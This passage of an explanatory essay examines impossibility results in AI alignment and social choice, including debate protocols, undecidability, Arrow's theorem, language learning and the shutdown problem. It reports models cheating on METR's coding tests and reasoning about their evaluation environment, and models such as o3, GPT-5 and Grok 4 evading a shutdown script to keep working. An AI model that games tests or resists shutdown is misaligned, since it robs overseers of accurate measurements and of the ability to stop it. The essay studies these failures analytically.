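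The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any one of many steps could overturn them. One had about 30 statements when less than half of it had been written. At the points where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

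In the fourth step, they found the same kind of argument in free-form debates, so their structured format can't be the whole cause. It was less clear how much the tactic helped in those debates, since a dishonest debater had many other ways to confuse matters. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically, so a better physicist may have been able to find some of them. The theoretical problem requires flaws that are infeasible to find, and the experiments show only that these debaters couldn't find them.

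Years before the experiments with people, Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and others had pointed out that playing well might take an infeasible amount of computation. The experiments showed that such situations arise often, in ordinary language, on questions unrelated to factoring.

Barnes and Christiano expect debate between debaters of realistic power to solve only problems in the class MA, which have proofs short enough to write out in full for a verifier who may toss coins. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is a severe restriction because a computation that is short for an AI system may become far too long to write down when a person must be able to judge every step.

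### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later treated the problem formally in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which changed the rules so that nobody has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives a probability for each. Alice then picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and a human judge rules on the last subclaim.

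A single round with ten subclaims shows the idea. Suppose exactly one subclaim is false and neither player can tell which. Bob says just that, which gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. Alice's reward is the size of Bob's error if she gets its direction right, and she loses the same amount if she gets it wrong. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

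0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Her obfuscated argument earns her nothing, although Bob never found the error.

Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same answer. Alice wins only 0.1 from her bet, but Bob has turned a true conclusion into a false one because small errors on the subclaims add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a condition they call ρ-stability, which requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

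A chain of ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most did has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The designer chooses ρ in advance, and rewards grow by that factor each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

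With *d* rounds after the opening claim, the theorem has two halves:

- **Completeness.** An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, on nearly all questions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be ρ-stable.
- **Soundness.** For any Alice, there is a Bob not too much larger than she is who holds her average reward to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. This half needs neither assumption.

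Stability determines how many debates the method saves. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, opponents who pick subclaims at random need about 10³ = 1,000 debates to catch one hidden flaw. With ρ = 4, about 4³ = 64 debates are enough for a useful training signal, but with ρ = 10 the method saves no debates.

The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's own probability. But the bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per round, so each additional subclaim multiplies the bound by about eight, and with ten subclaims the factor is about a billion. The proof builds Bob using the true answers at every step, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not whether training would find him. The guarantee is also an average over questions and assumes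 that the judge makes no systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues haven't tried the protocol on trained debaters.

Barnes and Christiano had already suggested that one can trust an argument if it stays correct unless it has *many* flaws. The new theorem makes this idea precise and shows how to reward such arguments. The protocol still rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical steps, which tend to be fragile. The honest physics arguments of 2020 sound fragile too, and the protocol might well have rejected them. So part of the barrier came from the rules of debate, and part of it remains for true conclusions that have only fragile arguments, though nobody has proved that every protocol must reject these conclusions.

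### Undecidability and the verification of AI systems

The search has gone much worse for arguments from the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. Given any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem.

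They also cite Rice's theorem, a more general result that Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning a property that some programs have and others don't. The theorem applies only to programs' behaviour, so an algorithm can still easily check whether a program's text is under 100 lines long.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment.

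Informally, the claim is that nobody can reliably tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Software engineers prove things about programs every day, which they should rarely be able to do if the claim were true of the programs people write. For example, suppose a program looks up entry *i* in a list numbered 0 to 9. An analysis tool can work out the range in which *i* must lie without trying every input. If the range is 0 to 9, the lookup is safe. If the tool can establish only that *i* is between 0 and 12, it reports a possible error, even if *i* never exceeds 9.

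Such false alarms are the closest analogue. Rice's theorem implies that a tool that always gives an answer and never passes a faulty program must reject some correct ones. In practice, however, most false alarms come from the coarse approximations that keep a tool fast, and very few come from programs that encode a halting problem. The fourth step of the procedure therefore fails.

Engineers have gone much further than checking list entries. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines.

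Verifying some programs doesn't guarantee that the same methods will work on others, because people choose the programs they verify. The seL4 team designed theirs with the proof in mind, while nobody designs a trained network to be easy to reason about. Arbital draws a parallel with protein folding. Predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold is extremely hard in the general case, but the proteins in cells fold reliably because evolution has selected for ones that do.

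Small programs can be hard to analyze too. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016 preprint) mentions about 40 machines, each with only five working states, that seemed never to halt, although nobody had proved it. Volunteers settled the last of these in 2024, so the machines could be decided one by one, but doing so took decades.

This reply is correct about trained networks, but it attributes the difficulty of verifying them to opacity, while the theorem attributes it to the halting problem. An ordinary network carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations to produce one output, so it always halts, and the halting problem can't be what makes it hard to verify.

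Alfonseca and colleagues answer that methods for restricted classes of programs are useless here, partly because superintelligent machines will be written in languages that can express any computation. But seL4 is written in C, which is such a language apart from limits on memory. They also say that a test for harmfulness will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. That is true if the test must give a verdict on every program, but a test that may answer "don't know" can avoid false verdicts altogether if it rejects some safe systems.

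The preprint is more cautious in one respect. It grants that people run billions of programs without proof of their safety and are confident for practical purposes. It says only that it "is not obvious" whether this would extend to superintelligence. That would be the second outcome, in which we should expect an analogue later. The preprint argues that programs which learn are harder to predict, which is a sensible reason to expect trouble but has little to do with undecidability.

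### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but deny that it rules out building an aligned system. Their argument in the preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), depends on the word "arbitrary". They argue that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, but designers can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they say, designers should guarantee that the system halts.

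Suppose a network always halts and takes inputs of L bits, and a judge function marks each output as acceptable or not. Whether every output is acceptable is then decidable, because one could run all 2^L inputs and check the verdicts. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that means about 10^236 runs. Melo and colleagues admit that this is hopeless and prefer a filter, in which the judge function checks each output as it appears and a harmless default replaces any that fails.

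They also point out that the guarantee breaks easily. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of words always halts, but a program that calls the model repeatedly may not, and a judge function for single answers does not evaluate a long series of actions. A counter that forces the whole system to stop restores the halting guarantee but doesn't supply a judge function for the series.

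"Resolve" is too strong a word, because halting removes the obstacle in Rice's theorem but leaves two others, the astronomical number of cases and the lack of a judge function that captures what people want. Neither depends on undecidability. The paper is most useful for showing that undecidability was not the main problem.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that checking one finite machine is not enough, because a system that modifies itself may turn into another. It uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in *all* finite structures. But that theorem requires that there be no upper limit on the size of the structures. If memory has any fixed limit, there are finitely many configurations and the question is decidable again. The paper also argues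 that checking a single finite system can be intractable in the worst case, which seems much closer to the difficulty engineers have.

### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking has a more convincing analogue. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

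The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
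| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and values above 270 hours are far outside the range in which the test is reliable. From other benchmarks and the general trend, METR judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it.)

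The episode confirms that a capable system will exploit the gap between a proxy and the real goal without being asked, and that the effect can be large. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The episode is much weaker evidence for the unhackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost any proxy *can* be hacked when a system may choose among all stochastic policies.

One reason is that the theorem's definition of a hack requires the true reward to fall. If a model cheats on a task it would otherwise have failed, its score rises but the true result stays the same, so the cheating doesn't meet the definition. Showing a hack in this sense would require evidence that the model cheated on a task it could have done honestly, and METR's figures don't separate the two cases.

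The theorem also doesn't predict how often a system will hack its proxy. METR believes the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, neither of which appears in the theorem. The scores in METR's test were also not the rewards used to train the model. Presumably the model learned to exploit loopholes during training, on other tasks, but the test can't show that.

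A better comparison would be to train similar systems on proxies of varying quality, with the same tasks and instructions, and measure both the proxy and the true reward throughout training. If the true reward fell only where the environment had bugs, careful engineering might be enough to prevent it. If it also fell in environments without bugs, because the proxy rewarded slightly the wrong things, the result would be much closer to what the theorem describes.

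In the same test, METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. This resembles program D in Turing's proof, which consults a prediction about itself and does the opposite. But D contains a copy of its examiner, while a model needs only some clue that it is being tested to behave differently. Removing those clues should therefore fix the problem in the model, but it would not rule out D.

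Observation is especially unreliable for this kind of barrier because the system may affect what the observer sees. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was overt and that OpenAI reported its own incidents, since more serious misbehaviour would probably have come to light as well. If a later model showed far fewer of these tendencies, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Finding no cheating would then be weak evidence that there was none.

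## Adopting an escape and checking whether the difficulty returns

An escape blocks one proof, but the difficulty may come back by another route, as it did in the consensus problem, where relying on ordered broadcasts came close to assuming agreement. A theorist who has found an escape should therefore adopt it and look for the difficulty again:

1. Write out the escape as a complete new set of assumptions, including any that it adds.
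2. State the original goal in plain words and keep it fixed. Otherwise the escape may succeed only by aiming at something easier.
3. Run the old proof again under the new assumptions. Find the line that fails and try to repair it.
4. Look for a new cost, meaning something that the old assumptions guaranteed and the new ones don't.

The difficulty may disappear, return unchanged, return in a weaker form, or move to another part of the problem. The procrastination paradox, which affects some agents designed to trust their successors, is an example of the last outcome. Philosophers of truth call the return of a paradox "revenge". For instance, someone who escapes from "this sentence is false" by calling it neither true nor false still has to deal with "this sentence is not true".

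### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow wanted a rule for turning people's rankings of some alternatives into a single social ranking. Majority voting on pairs doesn't always produce one. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle. In 1951 Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states his conditions in their modern form:

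- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every two alternatives, and if x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
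- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

With at least three alternatives and finitely many people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Theorists most often blame the requirement that the social ranking be transitive, which is part of the second condition. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) quotes Blair and Pollak's view that transitivity is "probably the least defensible" of Arrow's conditions. Theorists have weakened it in stages, and have also tried weakening independence. In the table, a person or group has a veto if y never ranks above x in the social ranking when that person, or everyone in that group, prefers x to y.

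| Relaxed condition | Conditions kept | What every such rule has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All except non-dictatorship, with at least three alternatives | A dictator |
| Ties need not be transitive, but strict preferences must be | The same | An oligarchy, whose members decide when they agree and each have a veto |
| Strict preferences need only be free of cycles | Unrestricted domain and independence, plus equal treatment of candidates and a rule that extra support never hurts | A group with a veto, in any division of the voters into at most as many groups as there are candidates |
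| A change in preferences about other alternatives may turn a strict ranking of x and y into a tie, but may not reverse it | Unrestricted domain, social ordering and weak Pareto, with at least four alternatives | A voter with a veto |

An oligarchy arises, for example, under a unanimity rule, which ranks one candidate above another only if every voter agrees and otherwise declares a tie. If two voters rank the candidates CAB and BCA, C ranks above A, but A ties with B and B ties with C. The strict preferences are transitive, but the ties are not. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that requiring only strict preferences to be transitive is compatible with Arrow's other conditions, though he noted that few people would find his rule attractive. Allan Gibbard then proved that every rule meeting these conditions is an oligarchy, which under the unanimity rule includes every voter. His proof first appeared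 in a term paper for a Harvard seminar taught by Arrow, John Rawls and Sen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

Strict preferences don't even need to be transitive for us to choose a winner. It is enough that they never form a cycle, because a finite list of candidates then always contains one that no other candidate beats. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that vetoes remain even under this weaker condition. We can prove this for three candidates with the cyclic rankings we used before. Divide the voters into three groups and suppose that none has a veto. Any two groups that agree can then override the third. Let the groups rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B over the second group's objection, B beats C over the third's, and C beats A over the first's. These preferences form a cycle, so some group must have a veto.

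With three candidates and three voters, the group with a veto may be a single person. If we instead divide 3,000 voters into three equal groups, the theorem guarantees only that some group of 1,000 has a veto. A rule that requires a majority of more than two thirds then avoids cycles among three candidates, and no individual can block the result. But with five candidates the required majority rises to more than 80%, which Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider impractical for many elections. So the barrier returns in a weaker form each time, and how much weaker depends on the number of voters and candidates.

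Nicholas Baigent's 1987 theorem, in the last row of the table, shows that weakening independence alone doesn't help much either. But Holliday and Kelley prove that weakening both conditions together avoids such an impossibility. They argue that independence ignores something relevant. If two voters out of three prefer A to B and everyone puts C last, that majority seems a good enough reason to rank A above B. In the cyclic case, the same majority prefers A to B, but the three candidates are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally cannot rank one candidate above another without creating a cycle.

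*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) defends Split Cycle, a voting method that uses this freedom and gives no voter a veto. It ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them BCA and three rank them CAB. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Split Cycle ignores C's victory over A, so A wins.

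The third and fourth steps of the procedure reveal the drawbacks of this escape. If B had not stood, C would have defeated A by 5 to 4. The method also doesn't produce the ranking that Arrow wanted, because A defeats B and B defeats C, but A does not defeat C. With one voter for each of the three rankings, no candidate defeats another, so choosing a winner requires a further procedure. These drawbacks may be acceptable in an election, since voters need a winner more than a complete ranking, but for someone who needs the ranking itself, the difficulty remains in a different form.

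#### Adding information about the strength of preferences

Another escape is to collect more information than rankings provide. We might let each person report a utility, a number that measures how strongly they prefer one alternative to another. Sen proved in 1970 that the difficulty remains unless we can compare utilities between people.

Suppose Ann gives x a utility of 10 and y a utility of 0, while Bob gives x a utility of 4 and y a utility of 5. Adding the numbers favours x by 14 to 5. But if nobody can say how Bob's units compare with Ann's, the rule has to give the same answer when we multiply all of Bob's numbers by 100. The totals are then 410 for x and 500 for y, so y wins.

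The same problem arises for rules that don't add utilities. Changing a person's unit and zero point can turn any two utilities with x above y into any other two with x above y, so a rule that must ignore such changes can't use the size of the gap between x and y. Independence forbids measuring that gap against a third alternative. The rule can use only how each person ranks x and y, so Arrow's proof goes through as before and the barrier returns, even though the reports contain more numbers.

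If utilities are comparable, adding them satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that one can also rank candidates by their median grade, so that a candidate graded "excellent", "good" and "poor" counts as "good". This satisfies the conditions restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had not covered this possibility. However, voters need a shared understanding of the grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2016 result by Michael Morreau that if people may have very different thresholds for each grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility returns.

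The difficulty does disappear in one case. Suppose the candidates lie along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then always yields a ranking if the number of voters is odd. But Holliday and Kelley object that a constitution can't discard an election whenever the ballots fail to fit this pattern. The escape explains why many votes avoid the difficulty, but it doesn't provide a rule for the rest.

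### Learning a language from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold studied what a learner can infer from examples of an unknown language. A language here is any infinite set of strings. The learner knows a list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one of them, K. The adversary shows strings from K one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K. The learner identifies K "in the limit" if all guesses are correct from some point on. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess was correct or which strings lie outside K.

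Gold proved that this is impossible for many collections of languages, including some simple ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains the proof using sets of integers instead of languages. In a simplified version, the candidates are "all integers", "all integers from 0 upwards", "all integers from −1 upwards", and so on.

The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, because it would be the correct answer if the adversary continued for ever. The adversary then shows −1 and continues with larger positive numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. In the end the adversary has shown every integer, so K is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

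#### Producing new strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming K to producing new strings from K. From some point on, every string the learner outputs must belong to K and must not have appeared yet. In the integer example, the learner can name the number one higher than the highest seen so far, which belongs to every candidate that fits the evidence. Gold's adversary can still make the learner unsure which language is K, but that uncertainty no longer causes an error.

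Their theorem says that the same is possible for *every* countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. The obvious method is to assume that the first language is K until some string contradicts it, then to assume the second, and so on. That fails if an earlier candidate contains everything in K and more besides, because no example from K will ever contradict it. Suppose the list is as follows and K is L₂:

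| Candidate | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| L₁ | All positive integers |
| L₂ | All even positive integers |
| L₃ | 2, 4 and all multiples of 100 |
| L₄ | 2, 4, 6, 8 and all multiples of 1,000 |

The obvious method would stay with L₁ for ever and might keep producing odd numbers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method considers one more candidate at each step and drops those that the examples contradict. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list. The method outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate it has found. After the examples 2, 4 and 6, it drops L₃, which lacks 6. L₁ and L₂ are both critical, so the method outputs 8, the lowest unseen number in L₂.

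This works in general because K eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K lacks some string in K. The adversary must eventually show that string, which eliminates the candidate, and there are only finitely many earlier candidates. Once K is critical, every later critical candidate is a subset of K, so the learner can safely use its strings without knowing which candidate is K.

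#### When the limit returns

The example also shows a drawback. Suppose the fourth number is 8. L₄ now fits all the examples and is a subset of L₂, so the method moves to L₄ and outputs 1,000. This is correct because 1,000 is even, but the method has given up nearly all the other even numbers. With a longer list, it may keep moving to ever thinner subsets of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. They compare the method's early errors, made while its candidate is still too broad, with hallucination. They asked whether a trade-off between valid and varied output is unavoidable. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) took up this open question in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

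Gold's limit returns in full under a strict demand for breadth, which requires that, from some point on, the strings the learner might produce next are *exactly* the unseen strings of K. In the integer example, suppose the adversary has shown every number from −5 to 20. If K is "from −5 upwards", the learner must never produce −6, but if K is "all integers", −6 must be among its possible outputs. The range of possible outputs of a learner that always got this right would identify K, so Gold's adversary can defeat it with the same sequence of numbers as before. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a limit of this kind for a large family of language models in *On the Limits of Language Generation*.

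Relaxing the demand weakens the limit again. Kleinberg and Fan Wei (2025) measured breadth by the share of K that the learner's outputs cover over time, counting along a fixed list of K's strings. They showed that a learner can guarantee a positive share and still eventually stop making errors. In a 2026 paper, they proved that the best share a learner can guarantee is one half. It can't guarantee more because the adversary shows one string for every string the learner outputs and can always take the next unused string on the list, so even a learner that knows K gets only every other one.

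*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that strong impossibility results return for learners that must achieve breadth promptly while remaining consistent with K. Allowing hallucinations can make breadth possible, and the learner can keep them rare but not avoid them entirely. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate of hallucination and every level of breadth, some collection of languages allows that combination but no stricter one. It leaves open when accepting more errors allows more breadth.

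Whether Gold's barrier was an artifact therefore depends on the goal. It was an artifact if the goal is only to produce valid sentences, which never required identifying the language, but it remains if the goal is to produce the language's full range. Between these goals, the theorems describe a trade-off against an adversary who can present examples in any order, and they mostly ignore how much computation the learner needs. The trade-off may be milder in practice, because real training data come from people who aren't trying to mislead the learner.

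### The shutdown problem

In AI alignment, an escape is often a new design. An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked for an agent that tolerates being switched off or altered, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as the system changes. They looked for a utility function that would meet all these demands but didn't find one.

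Suppose a robot collects 10 coins if it runs all day and 2 if it shuts down early. The chance that someone will press the shutdown button is 50%, but the robot can reduce it to 1% by tampering with the button. If its utility is the number of coins, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average and tampering is worth 9.92, so it tampers. We could give it a utility of 20 for shutting down, but then it would press the button itself.

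A more careful design, which builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, gives the robot a bonus of 8 for shutting down early. This is just enough to make both outcomes worth 10, so the robot has no reason to influence the button. But Soares and colleagues found that the difficulty reappeared elsewhere. With this bonus, the robot values every plan by what it would achieve if nobody pressed the button. So if it builds a helper, it won't spend even the few resources needed to connect the helper to the button, because the connection would be useful only after a press.

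They also found that such an agent may try to "manage the news". Suppose a mine is equally likely to yield 10 coins or 4, and the robot can arrange for someone to press the button exactly when the yield is 4. If the bonus depends on what the robot would expect to collect given that nobody presses, this plan gives the robot an expected 10 coins, while leaving the button alone gives it only 7. The robot therefore causes a shutdown whenever the yield is 4. Basing the bonus on what would happen if something prevented the press fixes this, because the absence of a press no longer counts as evidence about the mine. However, the robot still has no reason to connect its helpers.

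#### Thornley's theorems

Such failures might be the fault of particular utility functions. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems that cover a much wider range of agents. He asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six assumptions of the first theorem:

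- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of something better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it considers equally good.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.

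Suppose the agent can make a press more or less likely. If it prefers some prospect it expects without a press to some prospect it expects after one, the theorem implies that it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one.

An agent could avoid both only by having no such preference. This is very hard to arrange if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose the robot is indifferent between shutting down with 2 coins and running all day with 10. It prefers running all day with 11 coins to running all day with 10. By transitivity, it then prefers running all day with 11 to shutting down with 2, so it tampers with the button. Thornley developed this point in a second theorem, and a third shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the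 button.

Thornley's escape is to drop completeness. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, note that models of people and artificial agents often assume completeness, and survey reasons for doing without it. A person may have no preference between two careers and still have none after one of them offers slightly better pay. Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between lives of the same length. His robot would prefer 11 coins to 10 if it runs all day, and 3 to 2 if it shuts down early, but would have no preference between any full day and any short one. The first theorem then no longer applies.

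The design needs a further rule for uncertain outcomes. The agent prefers one plan to another if the first does at least as well for every possible length of life and better for at least one. Suppose tampering with the button costs one coin. The robot then gets 9 coins in a full day or 1 in a short day if it tampers, and 10 or 2 if it doesn't. It therefore leaves the button alone, whereas an ordinary maximiser would tamper because it would expect 8.92 coins from doing so and 6 otherwise.

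#### Whether the preferences stay incomplete

Incomplete preferences have a known weakness. Suppose the robot plans a full day with 10 coins. It has no preference between this and a short day with 2, so it may agree to swap. It has no preference between the short day and a full day with 9 coins either, so it may swap again. It has now lost a coin for nothing. The robot can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. But after the first swap it must refuse the second, just as if it preferred the short day to the full day with 9 coins. After many choices, it might behave much like an agent with complete preferences.

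John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that the pressure towards completeness goes further. An agent with incomplete preferences resembles a committee in which every member has a veto, like Gibbard's oligarchy, and the members can gain by making agreements in advance. Suppose one member cares only about coins on full days and another only about coins on short days. Two offers are equally likely. One adds 3 coins to a full day and takes 1 from a short day, and the other does the reverse. If the members judge each offer separately, one of them will veto it. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, both gain one coin on average. Their agreement sets a rate of exchange between full and short days, which the incomplete preferences lacked.

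Sami Petersen (2023) replied with a rule of choice that avoids the losing swaps, and argued that the rule narrows an agent's choices without making its preferences complete in general. Thornley's 2025 reply matters more for shutdown. He proved that his condition, together with some other conditions, leads to an agent that maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length of life is. The committee example shows why this might be enough. If the members give full and short days equal weight, leaving the button alone is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6, and tampering at a cost of one coin is worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Tampering changes the real chance of a short day but not the weights, so the robot gains nothing by tampering.

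So completeness alone doesn't bring back the resistance to shutdown. The resistance returns if the weights follow the real probabilities, or if some committee members care about the length of the day itself. Suppose one member values any full day at an extra 100 coins and another values any short day at an extra 100. If they agree on equal weights, the two bonuses cancel, leaving 10 coins for a full day against 2 for a short one, so the robot prefers full days and tampers. Whether Thornley's escape works depends on which kind of preferences the robot gets from training, which we can't determine by proving a theorem.

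#### The price of not caring

The same indifference causes problems outside the shutdown case. Suppose our robot can cross a motorway, with a 50% chance that a lorry destroys it after it has collected 2 coins, or take a safer detour that costs one coin. The numbers are the same as for tampering, so a robot that won't pay to protect itself from the button won't pay to avoid the lorry either. If a designer specifies that only the button ends a "life", the robot might treat somebody pulling out its plug as an accident and pay to prevent it. Thorstad argues that technical solutions of this sort impose a high "safety tax" in reduced performance.

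The design is also limited when tampering costs the robot no coins or even gains it some. If disabling the button saves a coin on both full and short days, the rule requires the robot to disable it. The design removes the motive to resist shutdown for its own sake, but the robot can still have other reasons to disable the button.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a related model, in which every act pairs a task with a shutdown instruction. It requires preferences between tasks and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. With non-Archimedean utilities, some goods take absolute priority over others. If obedience to the button had such priority, no number of coins could tempt the robot to disobey. But the robot would also give up a full day's work for a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of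 obeying.

Thorstad also questions whether the original theorem describes the case people worry about. When he asks his dog to drop something it would rather eat, the dog does so. An agent might likewise prefer to continue but prefer to stop *if asked*. This helps with obeying a request, but less with allowing the request to be made, since a dog that obeys when told may still carry its find out of earshot. Thorstad's stronger point is that if an agent's plans would lead to the end of humanity and it cares at all about people, it may well prefer to be shut down. Thornley's first theorem then predicts that it will seek shutdown. Thorstad therefore drops the demand that an agent never cause its shutdown button to be pressed, but this changes the goal and doesn't address the concern of anyone who wants the decision to remain with people.

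#### Experiments with shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose results Thorstad summarises, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Without further instructions, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. The researchers then added increasingly explicit instructions:

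| Instruction in the user's prompt | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

A team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to ask for the next problem as usual. The models' resistance to shutdown disappeared, and it also disappeared when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them.

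Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is true when the models are told to comply, but without that instruction all three resisted most of the time. His stronger argument is that one study of one harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes. The effect of clearer wording also suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models had been told to finish the problems. A stable preference for staying on should have been less sensitive to wording.

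None of these models was trained to have incomplete preferences, so the results don't test Thornley's escape. He and his colleagues have trained small agents in simple grid worlds with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. A more direct test would train two copies of one language model, one with this reward and one without, and give both the maths problems with shutdown clearly explained. Avoiding shutdown should lower the score in some runs and raise it in others, because the theory predicts that the specially trained copy will comply when resisting lowers its score but may resist when doing so raises it.

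## All the tests applied to one case: whether an agent can trust its successor's proofs

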